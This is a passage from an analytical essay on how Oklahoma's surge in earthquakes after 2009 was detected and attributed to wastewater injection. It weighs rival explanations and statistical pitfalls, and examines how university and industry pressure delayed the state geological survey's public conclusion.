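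A large area helps to check the counting, though. Ellsworth and colleagues divided much of the central and eastern United States into an eastern and a western area of equal size. The earthquakes in both were catalogued using the same procedures, so a change in how seismologists recorded them should have appeared in both. The eastern rate stayed nearly constant from 1930 to 2014. The western rate of earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 or more clearly changed twice, during the Denver earthquakes of the 1960s and again from 2009. To locate the later excess, the team compared the 2009–2014 count in each place with the number expected under an earlier hazard model. Central Oklahoma stood out, along with the Colorado–New Mexico border, the Dallas–Fort Worth area and an oil field in western Texas.

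The estimated increase can be even larger for a very small area. In *A Bayesian Change Point Model To Detect Changes In Event Occurrence Rates*, Gupta and Baker (2015) drew a circle with a 25-kilometre radius around a disposal well near Prague and removed the aftershocks. They estimated that the earthquake rate inside the circle had risen about 300-fold, most likely on 13 June 2009, with a 95% chance that the change fell between December 2008 and February 2010. The factor of 300 is uncertain because the circle had no recorded earthquakes for decades before the change, and a baseline near zero makes almost any increase look enormous. They also chose the location after the Prague earthquake had drawn attention to it.

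Choosing an area after seeing the data makes a result look more significant than it is, because anyone who looks at enough places will find a cluster somewhere. McClure and colleagues describe a similar problem at a geothermal field in California, where an earlier analysis had in effect tested at least 2,040 combinations of period, fluid volume and time lag. It found strong correlations with no delay for 1982 to 1991. In the other periods, even the highest correlations were usually weak and came at implausibly long delays, such as 89 or 170 months. These were almost certainly coincidences. For their own study, McClure and colleagues divided Oklahoma into a grid of blocks about 14 by 11 miles, looked in each block for a link between annual injection and earthquakes from 2000 to 2013, and combined the results for the state. The probability of so strong an association arising by chance was 3.7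 in a billion. Moving the grid by half a block raised that probability almost 70-fold, to 2.5 in ten million, but didn't change the conclusion.

The statewide result for 2009 would remain significant after a large correction of this kind. If an analyst had searched a million regions and periods, the probability would rise from 5 in 10^18 to 5 in a trillion. Aftershocks weaken the result far more than the choice of region does.

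### What an alarm would have done in 2009

Most of these analyses looked back at a change that was already known. In *Online Change Point Detection for Multivariate Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes Time Series*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closer to monitoring the earthquakes as they happened. They set up a detector on USGS data for Oklahoma from January 2000 to December 2007, then fed it later data month by month. The detector compared the number, location, depth and magnitude of recent earthquakes with those of past ones. It raised an alarm in June 2009.

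Two competing methods did badly on the same data. One raised an alarm in July 2007, well before the rise in M3+ earthquakes. The other had still not raised one by December 2018, after a year in which the state had about 900 of these earthquakes. An agency running such a system in 2009 would not have known which detector to trust. A simple count of M3+ earthquakes would have been a good check on all three detectors, and by December 2009 it would have supported the June alarm.

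Even an analyst who waited for the full 2009 total could have reported the change 5.3 years before the OGS blamed injection for most of the earthquakes. The two surveys did not publicly rule out ordinary fluctuation in Oklahoma until October 2013, the month Llenos and Michael's paper appeared. In the surveys' announcement, the USGS seismologist Bill Leith said that both the background rate and the triggering properties must have changed. But the main dispute had been about the cause of the increase, not the count. When Holland objected to the federal findings in April 2012, he told Ritter that clusters of earthquakes can occur naturally. No test of the rate alone could show whether this cluster was natural.

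## What else could have caused the earthquakes, and how was it ruled out?

By the end of 2009 a simple count could show that Oklahoma's earthquake rate had changed. Seismograms could not reveal the cause, because an induced earthquake sends out the same kinds of waves as a natural one. Investigators had to rely on circumstantial evidence, so they compared the times and places of the earthquakes with those of water injection and checked whether anything else fitted as well. For a while several other explanations seemed to fit. In June 2011 Holland had good recordings of a large swarm near Jones, a small town close to Oklahoma City, but he told Cameron (2011), a television reporter, that there was "no clear answer popping out".

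### Natural cycles and new instruments

Holland objected in 2012 that a few decades of records cannot rule out a natural cycle lasting thousands of years. A longer record helps a little. *Oklahoma's recent earthquakes and saltwater disposal* (Walsh and Zoback, 2015) reports about one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more per decade from 1882 until 2009, and 24 in 2014 alone. Other counts for 2014 are lower, but even the lowest, six, is 60 times the earlier rate.

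Still, 127 years is a short time in geology. The Meers fault in southwestern Oklahoma produced an earthquake of about magnitude 7 some 1,100 years ago, long before records began there. A longer historical record alone could never have ruled out a natural cause. The locations of the earthquakes were a better argument against one, since a natural cycle would not be expected to follow the disposal wells.

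Some geologists still defended a natural explanation. One of them, Brown, pointed to a worldwide rise in very large earthquakes since 2002, according to the news story *Geologist* (2014). A worldwide cause should also have produced more earthquakes away from injection wells, but in the midcontinent the number of those earthquakes stayed roughly constant. By then Holland was answering such arguments himself. He accepted that Oklahoma had had clusters of earthquakes before, but said that none came close to the current one.

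New instruments could not explain the increase either, because seismologists had been detecting nearly all M3+ earthquakes for decades. USArray, a network of portable seismometers that moved across the country, began to pass through the region in 2008, just before the count started to climb, but it mainly improved the detection of smaller earthquakes. Walsh and Zoback also found an increase at all magnitudes, including earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above, which people feel over a wide area.

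### A baseline that may not be natural

Oklahoma's oil industry is older than its seismic network, so nobody measured the earthquake rate before drilling began. In October 2015 the USGS seismologists Susan Hough and Morgan Page used archived reports and drilling permits to compare the state's twentieth-century earthquakes with the locations of wells. They concluded that oil operations may have induced most of the larger earthquakes (USGS, 2015). Companies began injecting wastewater into deep wells in the 1930s and injected more from about 1950, when they started using water to push oil out of ageing fields. Hough and Page think oil production near Edmond probably induced the magnitude 5.7 El Reno earthquake of 1952.

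If some of the earlier earthquakes were also induced, the usual baseline rate is too high. Suppose half of the 1.2 M3+ earthquakes a year before 2009 were induced. The natural rate would then be 0.6 a year, and the 20 earthquakes in 2009 would be about 33 times the natural rate instead of about 17 times. Comparing recent years with a baseline that includes induced earthquakes therefore understates how many earthquakes people have caused.

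The finding also weakens El Reno as a precedent that people could have cited in 2011 for a natural Oklahoma earthquake as large as the one at Prague, because El Reno may not have been natural. The evidence about any single old earthquake is thin, since it comes from old reports and permits rather than from nearby instruments. But Hough and Page found that earthquake rates since 2009 far exceed those at any time in the twentieth century, whatever caused the earlier earthquakes.

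### Fracturing, a lake and a river

Many people who suspected the oil industry blamed hydraulic fracturing, which made their suspicion easy to rebut. Within days of the Prague earthquake, federal, state and academic experts were telling reporters that it was natural. Mark Zoback, the Stanford geophysicist who later worked with Walsh, compared the energy of a typical fracturing tremor to that of a gallon of milk falling off a kitchen counter. Claims Journal reported that the Prague earthquake had released nearly 16,000 times as much energy as the largest tremor then linked to fracturing. Both comparisons were sound, but neither applied to disposal wells, and the county where the earthquake struck had 181 injection wells. Two years later, Bill Leith of the USGS was still explaining the difference. Insurance Journal's *USGS* (2013) quotes him as saying that "it's not the fracking process that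 causes these earthquakes".

For comparison, Ellsworth reports that companies carried out thousands of fracturing operations in Pennsylvania's Marcellus Shale after 2005, yet the regional seismic network detected only six earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more there, the largest of magnitude 2.3. Across the border in Youngstown, Ohio, a disposal well that apparently received much of its wastewater from Pennsylvania seems to have induced a magnitude 4.0 earthquake in December 2011.

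Fracturing could still have contributed to the earthquakes indirectly, because some of the water that companies force into a well flows back up and needs disposal. To estimate the largest share of disposed water that could have come from fracturing, Walsh and Zoback assumed that 30% of all fracturing fluid returned, the top of the usual range, and that all the returned fluid went into disposal wells. In the three areas of Oklahoma with the most earthquakes, this fluid still made up less than 5% of the disposed water in most years. The highest figure, for one area in 2013, was close to 20%. Nearly all the rest was brine that came up with the oil.

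In November 2013 a new swarm near Arcadia Lake, northeast of Oklahoma City, raised the possibility that the lake's water level was a cause. Holland, Gibson and Toth (2013), in *Southern Arcadia Lake, November 2013 Earthquake Swarm*, thought disposal an unlikely trigger because no disposal wells lay within several miles. They found a correlation with the water level "interesting" and wanted to investigate it. The idea was reasonable because deep reservoirs have induced earthquakes elsewhere, through the weight of the water and the pressure that spreads downward from it. But Leith wrote to Holland that the lake-level theory was "unlikely", according to KGOU's *State Geological Survey Stayed Silent After Linking Oklahoma Quakes to Oil Industry* (2015). Holland and colleagues had also noted that the new earthquakes might be an extension of the Jones swarm, which had been spreading outward for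 years and which changes in one lake could hardly explain.

The Canadian River was another possible cause. *Streamflow modulation of earthquake swarms in central Oklahoma* reports that earthquakes around Jones followed the river's flow with an average delay of 167 days, a statistically significant correlation. The river may well have affected when some faults slipped, but it was flowing past Jones long before 2009, so it does not explain why earthquakes became common only then.

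### Whether Prague was too large to be induced

Before 2011, the largest earthquake that scientists widely attributed to wastewater injection was a magnitude 4.8 earthquake at Denver. The Prague earthquake released about 22 times as much energy. Paul Earle of the USGS said at the time that a natural earthquake of that size could happen anywhere east of the Rockies.

News 9 (2013) reported that Keranen put seismographs in the ground the day after the first shock. Aftershocks cluster on faults that have slipped, so Keranen and colleagues could use their locations to map three fault planes that had ruptured one after another. The first rupture reached very close to active injection wells. About 30% of the early aftershocks were in the sedimentary layers that companies use for disposal, rather than the basement below. The team inferred that faults had sealed the injected water into compartments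 of an old oil field. Operators had already taken oil and water out of these compartments, so injection could have taken many years to raise the pressure above its original level. That would explain an 18-year delay, but it was an interpretation, because nobody had measured the pressure on the fault.

The order of the ruptures also suggested an answer to the objection about size, because injection only had to trigger the first shock, of magnitude 5.0. In 2014 Sumy, Cochran and others calculated that this shock had added stress to the part of the fault that ruptured less than a day later in the magnitude 5.7 earthquake. The USGS pointed out that, if they are right, the Prague earthquake was the largest ever linked to wastewater injection.

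*Were the 2011 Prague, Oklahoma Earthquakes Natural, Induced, or Something in Between?*, a conference abstract from December 2013, gives a different explanation. It uses a proposed upper limit on seismic moment, the standard physical measure of an earthquake's size:

maximum seismic moment = rigidity of the rock × total volume injected

Rigidity is the rock's resistance to shearing, roughly 30 billion pascals. The two wells Keranen's team focused on had taken nearly 100,000 cubic metres of water. Multiplying this volume by the rigidity gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁵ newton-metres, or about magnitude 4.3. If the formula holds, these wells had taken too little water to account even for the first shock. But five larger wells in the area had taken a total of about 12 million cubic metres. Their limit is 3.6 × 10¹⁷ newton-metres, or about magnitude 5.6, which is close to what happened.

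Walsh and Zoback do not accept that volume sets such a limit. They think injection only triggers the release of stored energy, so the size of the earthquake depends on the fault. They also found that injection around Prague rose rapidly in 2000 and then slowly declined, so no change in it matches the date of the earthquakes. They thought it was difficult to know whether the nearby wells, other wells in the area or natural processes had triggered the sequence.

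Later work made a physical connection more plausible. *Spatio-temporal evolution of the 2011 Prague, Oklahoma aftershock sequence revealed using subspace* (2017) increased the number of precisely located earthquakes fivefold. Most of the energy came from the basement, but many of the earthquakes were in the Arbuckle Group, the main disposal formation. The active fault therefore extends into the Arbuckle, which gives pressure a possible path down to the basement. Injection is the most likely explanation for the first shock at Prague, but the evidence does not show which wells were responsible.

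### Quiet wells and distant earthquakes

Most disposal wells have no known earthquakes near them, which shows that injection alone is not enough to cause earthquakes but doesn't rule it out as a cause elsewhere. People who doubted the link could still fairly ask why the same practice should be harmless in so many places. *High-rate injection is associated with the increase in U.S. mid-continent seismicity* (Weingarten, Ge and colleagues) describes 30 wells in the Michigan Basin with peak rates above 200,000 barrels a month and no associated earthquakes. The faults there may be far from slipping, or the water may have no path to them.

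Distance and delay were harder to deal with, because people normally look for a cause close to its effect. At Paradox Valley in Colorado, induced earthquakes appeared eight kilometres from the well within a year of regular injection and more than 12 kilometres away several years later. Even so, when the Arcadia Lake swarm began, Oklahoma officials thought it was enough to check for wells within a shorter distance. In News 9's *Latest Swarm Of OK Earthquakes Could Be Tied To Lake Arcadia*, Dana Murphy, a state corporation commissioner, said the nearest disposal wells were about six miles (10 kilometres) away. Holland saw no reason at that point to think the earthquakes were induced.

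In 2014 Keranen and a group of hydrogeologists built a computer model of the rock around Jones to examine how far the pressure could have travelled. They put in the reported injection at 89 wells from 1995 to 2012. Four very large wells in southeastern Oklahoma City together took about 4 million barrels a month. In the model, the raised pressure had spread 25 kilometres from these wells by December 2009 and about 35 kilometres by December 2012.

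The earthquakes spread in a similar way. Between March and October 2010 they moved northeast from Jones at 100 to 150 metres a day. This swarm made up about a fifth of all M3+ earthquakes in the central and eastern United States from 2008 to 2013. Its earthquakes tended to occur where the modelled pressure had risen by at least 0.07 MPa, about the pressure under seven metres of water. An increase that small can trigger an earthquake only if a fault is already very close to slipping. The four wells supplied about 85% of the added pressure. If pressure can travel that far, the lack of a well within six miles of Arcadia Lake was a poor reason to rule out injection.

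The model has weaknesses. Its results depend on how easily water moves through the rock, which researchers had measured in few places. Some areas where the modelled pressure was high enough to trigger earthquakes had none, perhaps because they lacked suitable faults. Walsh and Zoback doubted that a few large wells were the main problem. In the three areas they found most active, wells taking more than 400,000 barrels a month took 19%, 21% and 45% of the disposed water, so smaller wells took most of it in each area.

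### What the well records left out

Investigators rarely knew the stress or fluid pressure on a fault, and the monthly volumes and average pressures that operators had to report were a poor substitute. Operators measured pressure at the top of the well, which differs from the pressure at the bottom because of friction in the pipe and the weight of the water. Weingarten and colleagues found that operators reported the same pressure month after month for many wells, even as injection rates changed. Operators reported no surface pressure for several hundred wells with earthquakes nearby, although the weight of the water in a well can be enough to trigger an earthquake.

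The volume records had gaps too. Oklahoma's comprehensive data began in 1997, decades after injection began, and until 2011 it did not show whether a well was for disposal or for pushing out more oil. Walsh and Zoback found duplicate wells and wells with coordinates outside the state, but such errors affected only about 1% of the volume. Delay was a bigger problem, because when they submitted their paper in February 2015, the injection data still ended in 2013. They could not compare the hundreds of earthquakes in 2014 with that year's injection. Kansas had no monthly figures for individual wells, so their analysis had to stop at the state line even though the earthquakes continued across it.

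Routine earthquake locations could be wrong by 5 to 10 kilometres, so an earthquake beneath a well might be mapped far from it, and a natural one might be mapped beside a well. The connection with injection became clearer when USArray's instruments passed through the area around Fort Worth, Texas, and made locations there several times more accurate. The best-located earthquakes fell into eight groups, each within three kilometres of a well with a high injection rate. Oklahoma's instruments have improved a great deal since then. For the magnitude 5.1 earthquake near Prague in February 2024, USGS's *M 5.1* (2024) lists data from 64 stations and a depth accurate to within 0.7 kilometres.

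### Comparing wells, areas and years

Researchers could partly make up for the missing pressure data by comparing large numbers of wells. Weingarten and colleagues assembled records for about 188,000 injection wells in the central and eastern United States. They called a well "associated" with an earthquake if it was active at the time and within 15 kilometres, a distance that included 10 kilometres for errors in the earthquake's location. In the midcontinent, the number of M3+ earthquakes with no associated well stayed between about 10 and 25 a year from 1973 to 2014. The number with an associated well rose from between one and seven a year in the 1970s to more than 650 in 2014. A natural increase in earthquakes across the region should have raised both numbers.

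They then compared wells in four states with good records. Earthquakes were associated with 40% of the disposal wells with peak rates below 10,000 barrels a month, 61% of those with peak rates above 300,000, and 76% of the 45 wells that took more than a million barrels a month. A well's total lifetime volume made no clear difference, which suggests that fast injection is riskier than injecting the same volume over decades.

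The 40% figure reflects a loose definition. Fewer than 300 circles with a radius of 15 kilometres would equal the area of Oklahoma, which has thousands of injection wells, so many earthquakes would fall near one by chance. McClure and colleagues also criticised the method for treating each well as an independent observation. If ten wells surround one earthquake, all ten count as associated, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Fast wells might also be concentrated in places with more sensitive faults.

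Walsh and Zoback compared areas. They drew six of 5,000 square kilometres each and plotted monthly injection against earthquakes.

| Area | Injection | Earthquakes |
|---|---|---|
| Cherokee | Disposal in 2013 more than 10 times the rate of the early 2000s | Sharp increase from early 2013 |
| Perry | Disposal in 2013 about five times the rate of the early 2000s | Sharp increase after disposal accelerated in 2013 |
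| Jones | Disposal about 10 times the late-1990s rate by 2007 | Began in 2007; many near magnitude 4 in 2013 and 2014 |
| Enid | Little disposal | Few |
| Oklahoma City | Little disposal | Few |
| Ardmore | Over 40 million barrels a month for 15 years, nearly all to push out more oil | Few |

The Cherokee, Perry and Jones areas cover 8% of the state but had 71% of its recorded M3+ earthquakes. Ardmore is the most informative comparison, because operators injected more water there than in any of the other areas. They returned it to the shallower rock that the oil had come from, where it replaced fluid they had taken out. In the areas with many earthquakes, they injected it into the Arbuckle, close to the basement. This difference suggests that the amount of water injected matters less than where it goes and whether pressure builds up. Walsh and Zoback thought that taking oil and water out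 was unlikely to have caused the earthquakes, because the earthquakes were at least three to four kilometres from the producing rock and mostly of a kind that extraction does not tend to trigger.

Six areas are few, though, and areas differ in their geology as well as in their wells. McClure and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how this could mislead. Oil tends to collect in sedimentary basins, and basins might have fewer natural earthquakes than other places. A comparison between regions could then make injection look protective. Basin geology would be a confounder, a factor linked to both the suspected cause and the harm. They avoided this problem by comparing each block of land only with itself in other years, since its geology hardly changes over a decade or two. In simplified form, their model for a block in a given year is

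expected earthquakes = natural rate + β × barrels injected that year + carry-over from last year

where β is the number of extra earthquakes per barrel and the carry-over allows for aftershocks. If injection makes no difference, β is zero. To see how often chance alone would produce a good fit, they gave each block an injection history from another block, shifted it by a random number of years and fitted the model again.

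In Oklahoma, 14 of the 56 blocks with both injection and earthquakes passed the 5% significance threshold, compared with about three expected by chance. In California, three blocks passed, about as many as expected by chance, and the statewide result was not statistically significant. So the method does not always find a link where companies inject water. But it counts only earthquakes in the same year as the injection, and it cannot separate the effect of disposal from that of other oil activities that grew at the same time.

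When the OGS blamed injection in April 2015, the Prague study and the model of the Jones swarm were already available. The comparisons by Weingarten's and Walsh's teams didn't appear until that June, although Walsh and Zoback had discussed theirs with OGS scientists.

### When operators respond to earthquakes

Even a comparison over time can go wrong if earthquakes influence later injection. Statisticians call this time-varying confounding. Suppose every million barrels injected adds two earthquakes at either site. Site A also has six natural earthquakes a year, and site B has none. Both operators inject two million barrels in the first year. The operator at A sees ten earthquakes and halves its injection, while the operator at B sees four and increases it.

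| | Barrels, year 1 | Earthquakes, year 1 | Barrels, year 2 | Earthquakes, year 2 | Total barrels | Total earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 2 million | 10 | 1 million | 8 | 3 million | 18 |
| Site B | 2 million | 4 | 3 million | 6 | 5 million | 10 |

Site B took two million more barrels and had eight fewer earthquakes. Someone who compared the totals would conclude that each million barrels prevents four earthquakes, when it causes two. Comparing each site with itself gives the right answer in this example, but only because the water has its effect within the year. The problem returns if the effects take several years, because an analyst then needs the whole history of injection.

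Trying to fix this by comparing only sites that had equal numbers of earthquakes in the first year would hide part of the harm, because injection caused some of those earthquakes. It would also create a new bias. If two sites had the same number of early earthquakes but one had taken more water, that site probably has less sensitive faults and will have fewer earthquakes later.

*Time-Varying Confounding Bias in Observational Geoscience with Application to Induced Seismicity* (Xiao, Zigler and colleagues, 2025) uses weights instead. A site counts for more if its injection was surprising given its earlier earthquakes, for example because the operator kept pumping through a swarm. In the weighted data, injection no longer depends on earlier earthquakes. Xiao and colleagues tested this on 2,000 simulated datasets in which operators cut back after signs of earthquakes and otherwise slowly expanded.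 On average, a simple regression recovered 71% of the true effect, one that adjusted for the warning signs recovered 83%, and the weighted method recovered 99%.

Their real data were less conclusive. They divided 65 disposal wells around Fort Worth into 30 groups and studied 71 earthquakes over 28 months. Using the weighted method, they estimated that each additional million barrels raised the number of earthquakes by 2.8%, compared with 0.6% using the simple regression. When they used 50 groups, the effect disappeared. The data contained too few earthquakes to divide that finely.

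This bias probably had little effect on the early Oklahoma studies. McClure and colleagues knew of only one case through 2013 in which anyone there had cut injection in response to earthquakes. The bias becomes more serious once operators and regulators start to react, and it then makes injection look safer than it is.

### Blaming injection and blaming one well

The comparisons between areas and years support attributing Oklahoma's earthquakes in general to injection. So does the later fall in earthquakes after cuts to injection, which the Seismological Society of America's *Plugged Wells and Reduced Injection Lower Induced Earthquake Rates in Oklahoma* (2024) describes. But even when the statewide result is strong, the evidence about any one place can be weak. In McClure and colleagues' analysis, the block just northwest of Prague had 90 earthquakes, yet the probability of so close a match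 with injection arising by chance was 11%, too high for that block alone to pass the usual test for statistical significance.

Linking earthquakes to a particular well requires detailed local evidence, such as precise earthquake locations, a clear change at that well and few other wells nearby. Walsh and Zoback found a good example near Stillwater, where injection at one well rose from almost nothing to about 500,000 barrels a month in 2013 and earthquakes began around it soon afterwards. They considered such close matches relatively rare, and even a close match may not be enough. In January 2011, a series of small earthquakes in a part of southern Oklahoma that also had natural earthquakes coincided with fracturing at a nearby well. Holland put the chance that fracturing had caused them at 50%.

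When many wells raise the pressure in the same rock, there may be no single well that caused an earthquake. Suppose a fault slips when the pressure on it rises by 0.07 MPa, and four wells each add 0.02 MPa. Together they add 0.08 MPa, so the fault slips. Any three would add only 0.06 MPa, so every well was necessary but none was sufficient by itself. Six such wells would add 0.12 MPa, and removing any one would still leave 0.10 MPa, enough for the fault to slip. Each well's operator could then truthfully say that the earthquake would have happened without that well.

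## How much of the delay came from institutions rather than science?

Scientists at the OGS suspected an oil project of causing earthquakes about five years before the agency blamed wastewater injection for most of Oklahoma's earthquakes. Some of that time went into gathering evidence that nobody had in 2010. But emails, interviews and sworn testimony show that the agency also kept quiet about possibilities its own staff took seriously.

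### What OGS scientists thought in private

Late in 2013 Holland told Bill Leith of the USGS that the OGS had recognised "since early 2010" that the Jones swarm might be due to the "Hunton dewatering", an oil project east of Oklahoma City. He wrote that the agency would not discuss this publicly "until we can demonstrate that scientifically or not". Soraghan (2015) obtained the email under the state's open records law and published it in *Okla. agency linked quakes to oil in 2010, but kept mum*. In dewatering, a company pumps huge volumes of oily water out of an old field, separates the oil and injects the water deep underground. The 2014 computer model supported the OGS's suspicion, as the four large wells behind most of the added pressure in the model all belonged to a dewatering company, New Dominion.

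One OGS geologist, Dan Boyd, had suspected New Dominion even earlier. *Okla. scientists suspected quakes linked to oil 8 years ago* (Soraghan, 2015) describes one of the company's wells in southeast Oklahoma City, where injection rose from 12,000 barrels a day in 2004 to more than 92,000 in November 2006. An earthquake followed in December and one of magnitude 3.0 in February 2007, about three miles from the well. Boyd thought the case was "open-and-shut". Holland disagreed, and the evidence from 2007 gave his view some support, because there were only a few earthquakes and they soon died down.

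OGS scientists met New Dominion's founder that March, and the company agreed to pay for several new seismic stations. The stations improved the data, but the funding put the agency in an awkward position. After the Prague earthquake, the OGS director, Randy Keller, told a federal colleague that he had to "be careful" in contacting New Dominion, and mentioned the money.

In April 2012, federal scientists blamed human activity for the midcontinent's earthquakes. Keller objected publicly, calling a "rush to judgment" harmful to "state, public and industry interests" (*Oil state geologists disagree with USGS*, 2012). A year later Richard Andrews, a petroleum geologist at the OGS, wrote to a relative that the agency should not be telling people the earthquakes were natural. He blamed the dewatering and the injection that followed it, and said the agency's seismologists "couldn't track a bunny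 through fresh snow". Two years later, as interim director, he signed the statement blaming injection. His email shows that the agency's public position in 2013 left out a disagreement among its own scientists, though it adds nothing to the physical evidence.

### The 2013 meetings and the dean's draft

The OGS belongs to the University of Oklahoma's college of earth and energy. Holland reported to Keller, who reported to the college's dean, Larry Grillot, who reported to the university president, David Boren. Boren also sat on the board of Continental Resources, an oil company that had paid him more than $1.6 million in cash and stock since 2009. Continental's founder, Harold Hamm, had given the university more than $30 million (Soraghan, 2015, *Hamm sought meeting with OU’s Boren on Okla. quakes in 2011*). Grillot had spent 30 years at Phillips Petroleum and was a paid director of another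 oil company.

A week after the two surveys issued their joint statement in October 2013, Holland met a Continental executive, Jack Stark, in the office of Patrice Douglas, one of the state's elected oil and gas regulators. Holland told his bosses afterwards that Continental was nervous about any discussion of induced earthquakes and was "in the denial phase". Stark said Douglas had simply wanted to hear from both the industry and the seismologist.

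On 20 November Holland went to Boren's office for "coffee" with Boren and Hamm. He later called the meeting "just a little bit intimidating", according to KGOU's *Oil Executive’s Meeting With Oklahoma Seismologist* (2015). Boren called it "purely informational". In Soraghan's *Hamm says he wasn’t pressuring Okla. scientist, but seeking information* (2015), Hamm denied bullying anyone and said he had wanted to see the proof that hydraulic fracturing caused earthquakes. Continental did a lot of fracturing, but it did not operate in the areas with the most earthquakes. Holland confirmed that they discussed fracturing, so the best-known meeting may have had little to do with disposal wells. Hamm later urged Boren to stop Holland from talking to reporters about earthquakes at all.

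The evidence of interference with the agency's wording is more direct. In January 2014 Grillot sent Keller and Holland a draft position statement that attributed most of the recent earthquakes to "natural stresses". E&E News found that the phrase remained through at least seven revisions and appeared in the version the OGS posted on 18 February. Holland told a co-worker that the dean had written most of the statement. Holland thought the phrase was "problematic" because earthquakes triggered by injection also release natural stress. The attribution could therefore be true even if injection had triggered every earthquake, but few readers would have understood it that way.

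That same month, Grillot was helping university officials prepare to ask Hamm for $25 million for a new building. The records do not connect the request to the statement, and Hamm said he never seriously considered the request. In July 2014 Grillot wrote to colleagues that Hamm was upset enough to want "select OGS staff dismissed". KGOU's *Oil Executive Says He Didn’t Try To Get Oklahoma Earthquake Scientists Fired* quotes Hamm's denial: "Nobody asked for anybody to be removed." Grillot confirmed that he and Hamm had talked but said he never passed the complaint on. The university did not dismiss any OGS scientist.

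### What Holland said in 2015 and under oath in 2017

When Soraghan asked him in early 2015 about the meetings, Holland said that "none of these conversations affect the science" and that OGS scientists had the academic freedom they needed. He left the agency that summer and joined the USGS.

In October 2017 lawyers for a Prague resident suing New Dominion over earthquake damage questioned Holland under oath. He testified that he had resigned because Grillot reprimanded him for co-writing a peer-reviewed paper on induced earthquakes, according to E&E News. He called the agency's 2013 statement on Prague "misleading" and said a New Dominion executive had taken part in an OGS meeting to develop it. He said he had told Keller and Grillot on another occasion that the science could not rule out either a natural or a human cause, and "that got turned into a statement" that the earthquakes were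 natural (News 9, 2017). He also testified that Grillot and Keller edited his presentations, including those for scientific meetings. He said the coercion came from "my superiors" and not from industry (News 9, *Deposition Of Former State Seismologist Continues*, 2017).

Grillot denied pressing Holland to alter his research or conclusions. "That did not happen," he said in an Associated Press report. Boren said he had told Holland, in public and in private, that OGS researchers had full academic freedom.

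Holland's two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. In 2015 he was talking about his findings, while most of his testimony was about what he could say in public. He testified that he had academic freedom, but "we had to control the message". Neither setting was neutral, because he was still a university employee when he gave the first account and a possible witness for people suing an oil company when he gave the second. However, the 2014 emails support him on the wording of the statements.

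His statements about the Prague earthquake are harder to reconcile. In April 2015 he told Soraghan that there was not enough information to say whether it was natural. In 2017 he testified that by the time he left, a few months after that interview, he had been 80 to 90 percent certain that injection caused it. Either he changed his mind quickly, or he was more cautious in public than in private.

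### The case for waiting

State scientists had reason to be cautious about announcing a cause too early, because about one in six Oklahoma jobs depended on oil and gas and a false accusation could have eliminated some of them. Jeremy Boak, who became director of the Oklahoma Geological Survey (OGS) in July 2015, gave another reason in KGOU's *Federal Scientists Worried Oklahomans Were Getting Wrong Message On Earthquakes, Records Show* (2016). Regulators use OGS analyses to decide on well permits, and companies use them to challenge those decisions. A state researcher may have to defend a finding in a legal proceeding, so Boak thought state research needed stricter procedures from the start.

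The OGS also had practical reasons to hesitate. Murray and colleagues report that it had only about eight permanent seismographs until 2010. In 2014 Holland and colleagues put the number of disposal wells in the state at more than 4,000, too many to match reliably with earthquakes whose mapped locations could be kilometres off. These limits were a good reason for caution about linking particular earthquakes to particular wells, but a weaker reason to avoid blaming injection in general.

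The agency did not apply the same caution to natural explanations. A scientist who can't yet tell whether an earthquake is natural should say so, but in March 2013 the OGS said natural causes best fitted the data on Prague. When Leith objected that November to the Arcadia Lake theory, which the OGS had published, the agency's seismologist, Holland, replied that he was "quite skeptical myself" and had raised the lake because reporters kept asking about it. Meanwhile, the agency held back an idea that its staff had taken seriously for almost four years.

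Holland had already published a suspicion along with its uncertainty in 2011, when he reported about a 50% chance that fracturing had caused some small earthquakes in southern Oklahoma. The industry did not welcome that report either. Grillot forwarded it to oil executives within minutes, and after the head of an industry association complained about a related presentation, Holland deleted the words "disposal, recovery or fracturing" from a slide. The association denied trying to influence his findings. But the report still came out. A similar one on the Jones swarm in 2010 could have named dewatering as a possible cause, given the reasons for doubt, and listed the data needed to settle the question. Such a report might still have hurt New Dominion, but it would not have required anyone to close a well.

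Waiting also did harm. In 2013, the president of the same industry association cited Holland's doubts as evidence that human activity could not fully explain the earthquakes. In early 2015, the governor was still saying that many of them were natural. Companies increased the amount of waste fluid they injected in Oklahoma by 42% between 2010 and 2013.

### Two agencies with the same earthquakes

The USGS and the OGS were looking at much the same earthquakes, but USGS scientists worried most about a disaster without a warning, while OGS scientists also had to worry about wrongly accusing the state's main industry. After a magnitude 4.5 earthquake in December 2013, the OGS issued a statement that pointed to natural causes. "Alarm bells are ringing," the USGS geophysicist Robert Williams wrote to his colleagues. He was thinking of L'Aquila in Italy, where a court had convicted six earthquake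 experts of manslaughter for failing to warn residents before a deadly earthquake in 2009. A higher court later overturned the convictions.

This difference persisted when the two agencies drafted their joint statement of May 2014. According to emails that KGOU obtained, the USGS wanted to warn people about a possible earthquake larger than the one at Prague. The OGS resisted, and suggested adding that tornadoes were a bigger hazard. The agencies left out both points.

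The OGS came to its conclusion much later than the USGS, and the difference must come largely from the agencies' mandates, funding and staff. Missing well data cannot explain it, because federal and university researchers also struggled for years to get accurate, up-to-date injection records from the state regulator. Two agencies are too few to show how much each of the three mattered, and Oklahoma's permit cases also gave the OGS a legal burden that the USGS did not have.

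### Dividing the 6.3 years

The state's attribution lag ran from January 2009 to 21 April 2015. Dividing it between science and institutions requires choosing a date by which a careful state agency could have said that injection was probably causing most of the recent earthquakes. In the table, delay before that date counts as scientific and delay after it as institutional.

| When the OGS could have spoken | Reason for choosing this date | Scientific part | Institutional part | Institutional share |
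|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2012 | Federal scientists blamed human activity | 3.3 years | 3.0 years | 48% |
| October 2013 | The Prague study was out and the two surveys had ruled out ordinary fluctuation | 4.8 years | 1.5 years | 24% |
| May 2014 | The OGS itself called disposal a likely contributor | 5.3 years | 1.0 year | 15% |

A reasonable estimate is therefore that institutions caused one to three years of the delay, or roughly 15% to 50% of it. The 2012 date is unfair to the OGS because the federal abstract did not name injection as the cause. October 2013 seems the fairest date by which to expect a statement that said "probably" where the OGS later said "very likely".

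The lack of large comparisons of wells and areas, which did not appear until June 2015, does not rule out institutional delay, because the OGS reached its judgement that April without them. The Los Angeles Times reported that the agency relied on the rate of earthquakes and on their locations around operations that produced a lot of wastewater. The agency also changed its position during a change of leadership. Keller had retired at the end of 2014, Grillot was about to leave, and Andrews, who had mocked the natural explanation in private, was in charge. The timing suggests that people mattered as well as data, although the 579 earthquakes of 2014 would have made the old position hard to keep under any director.

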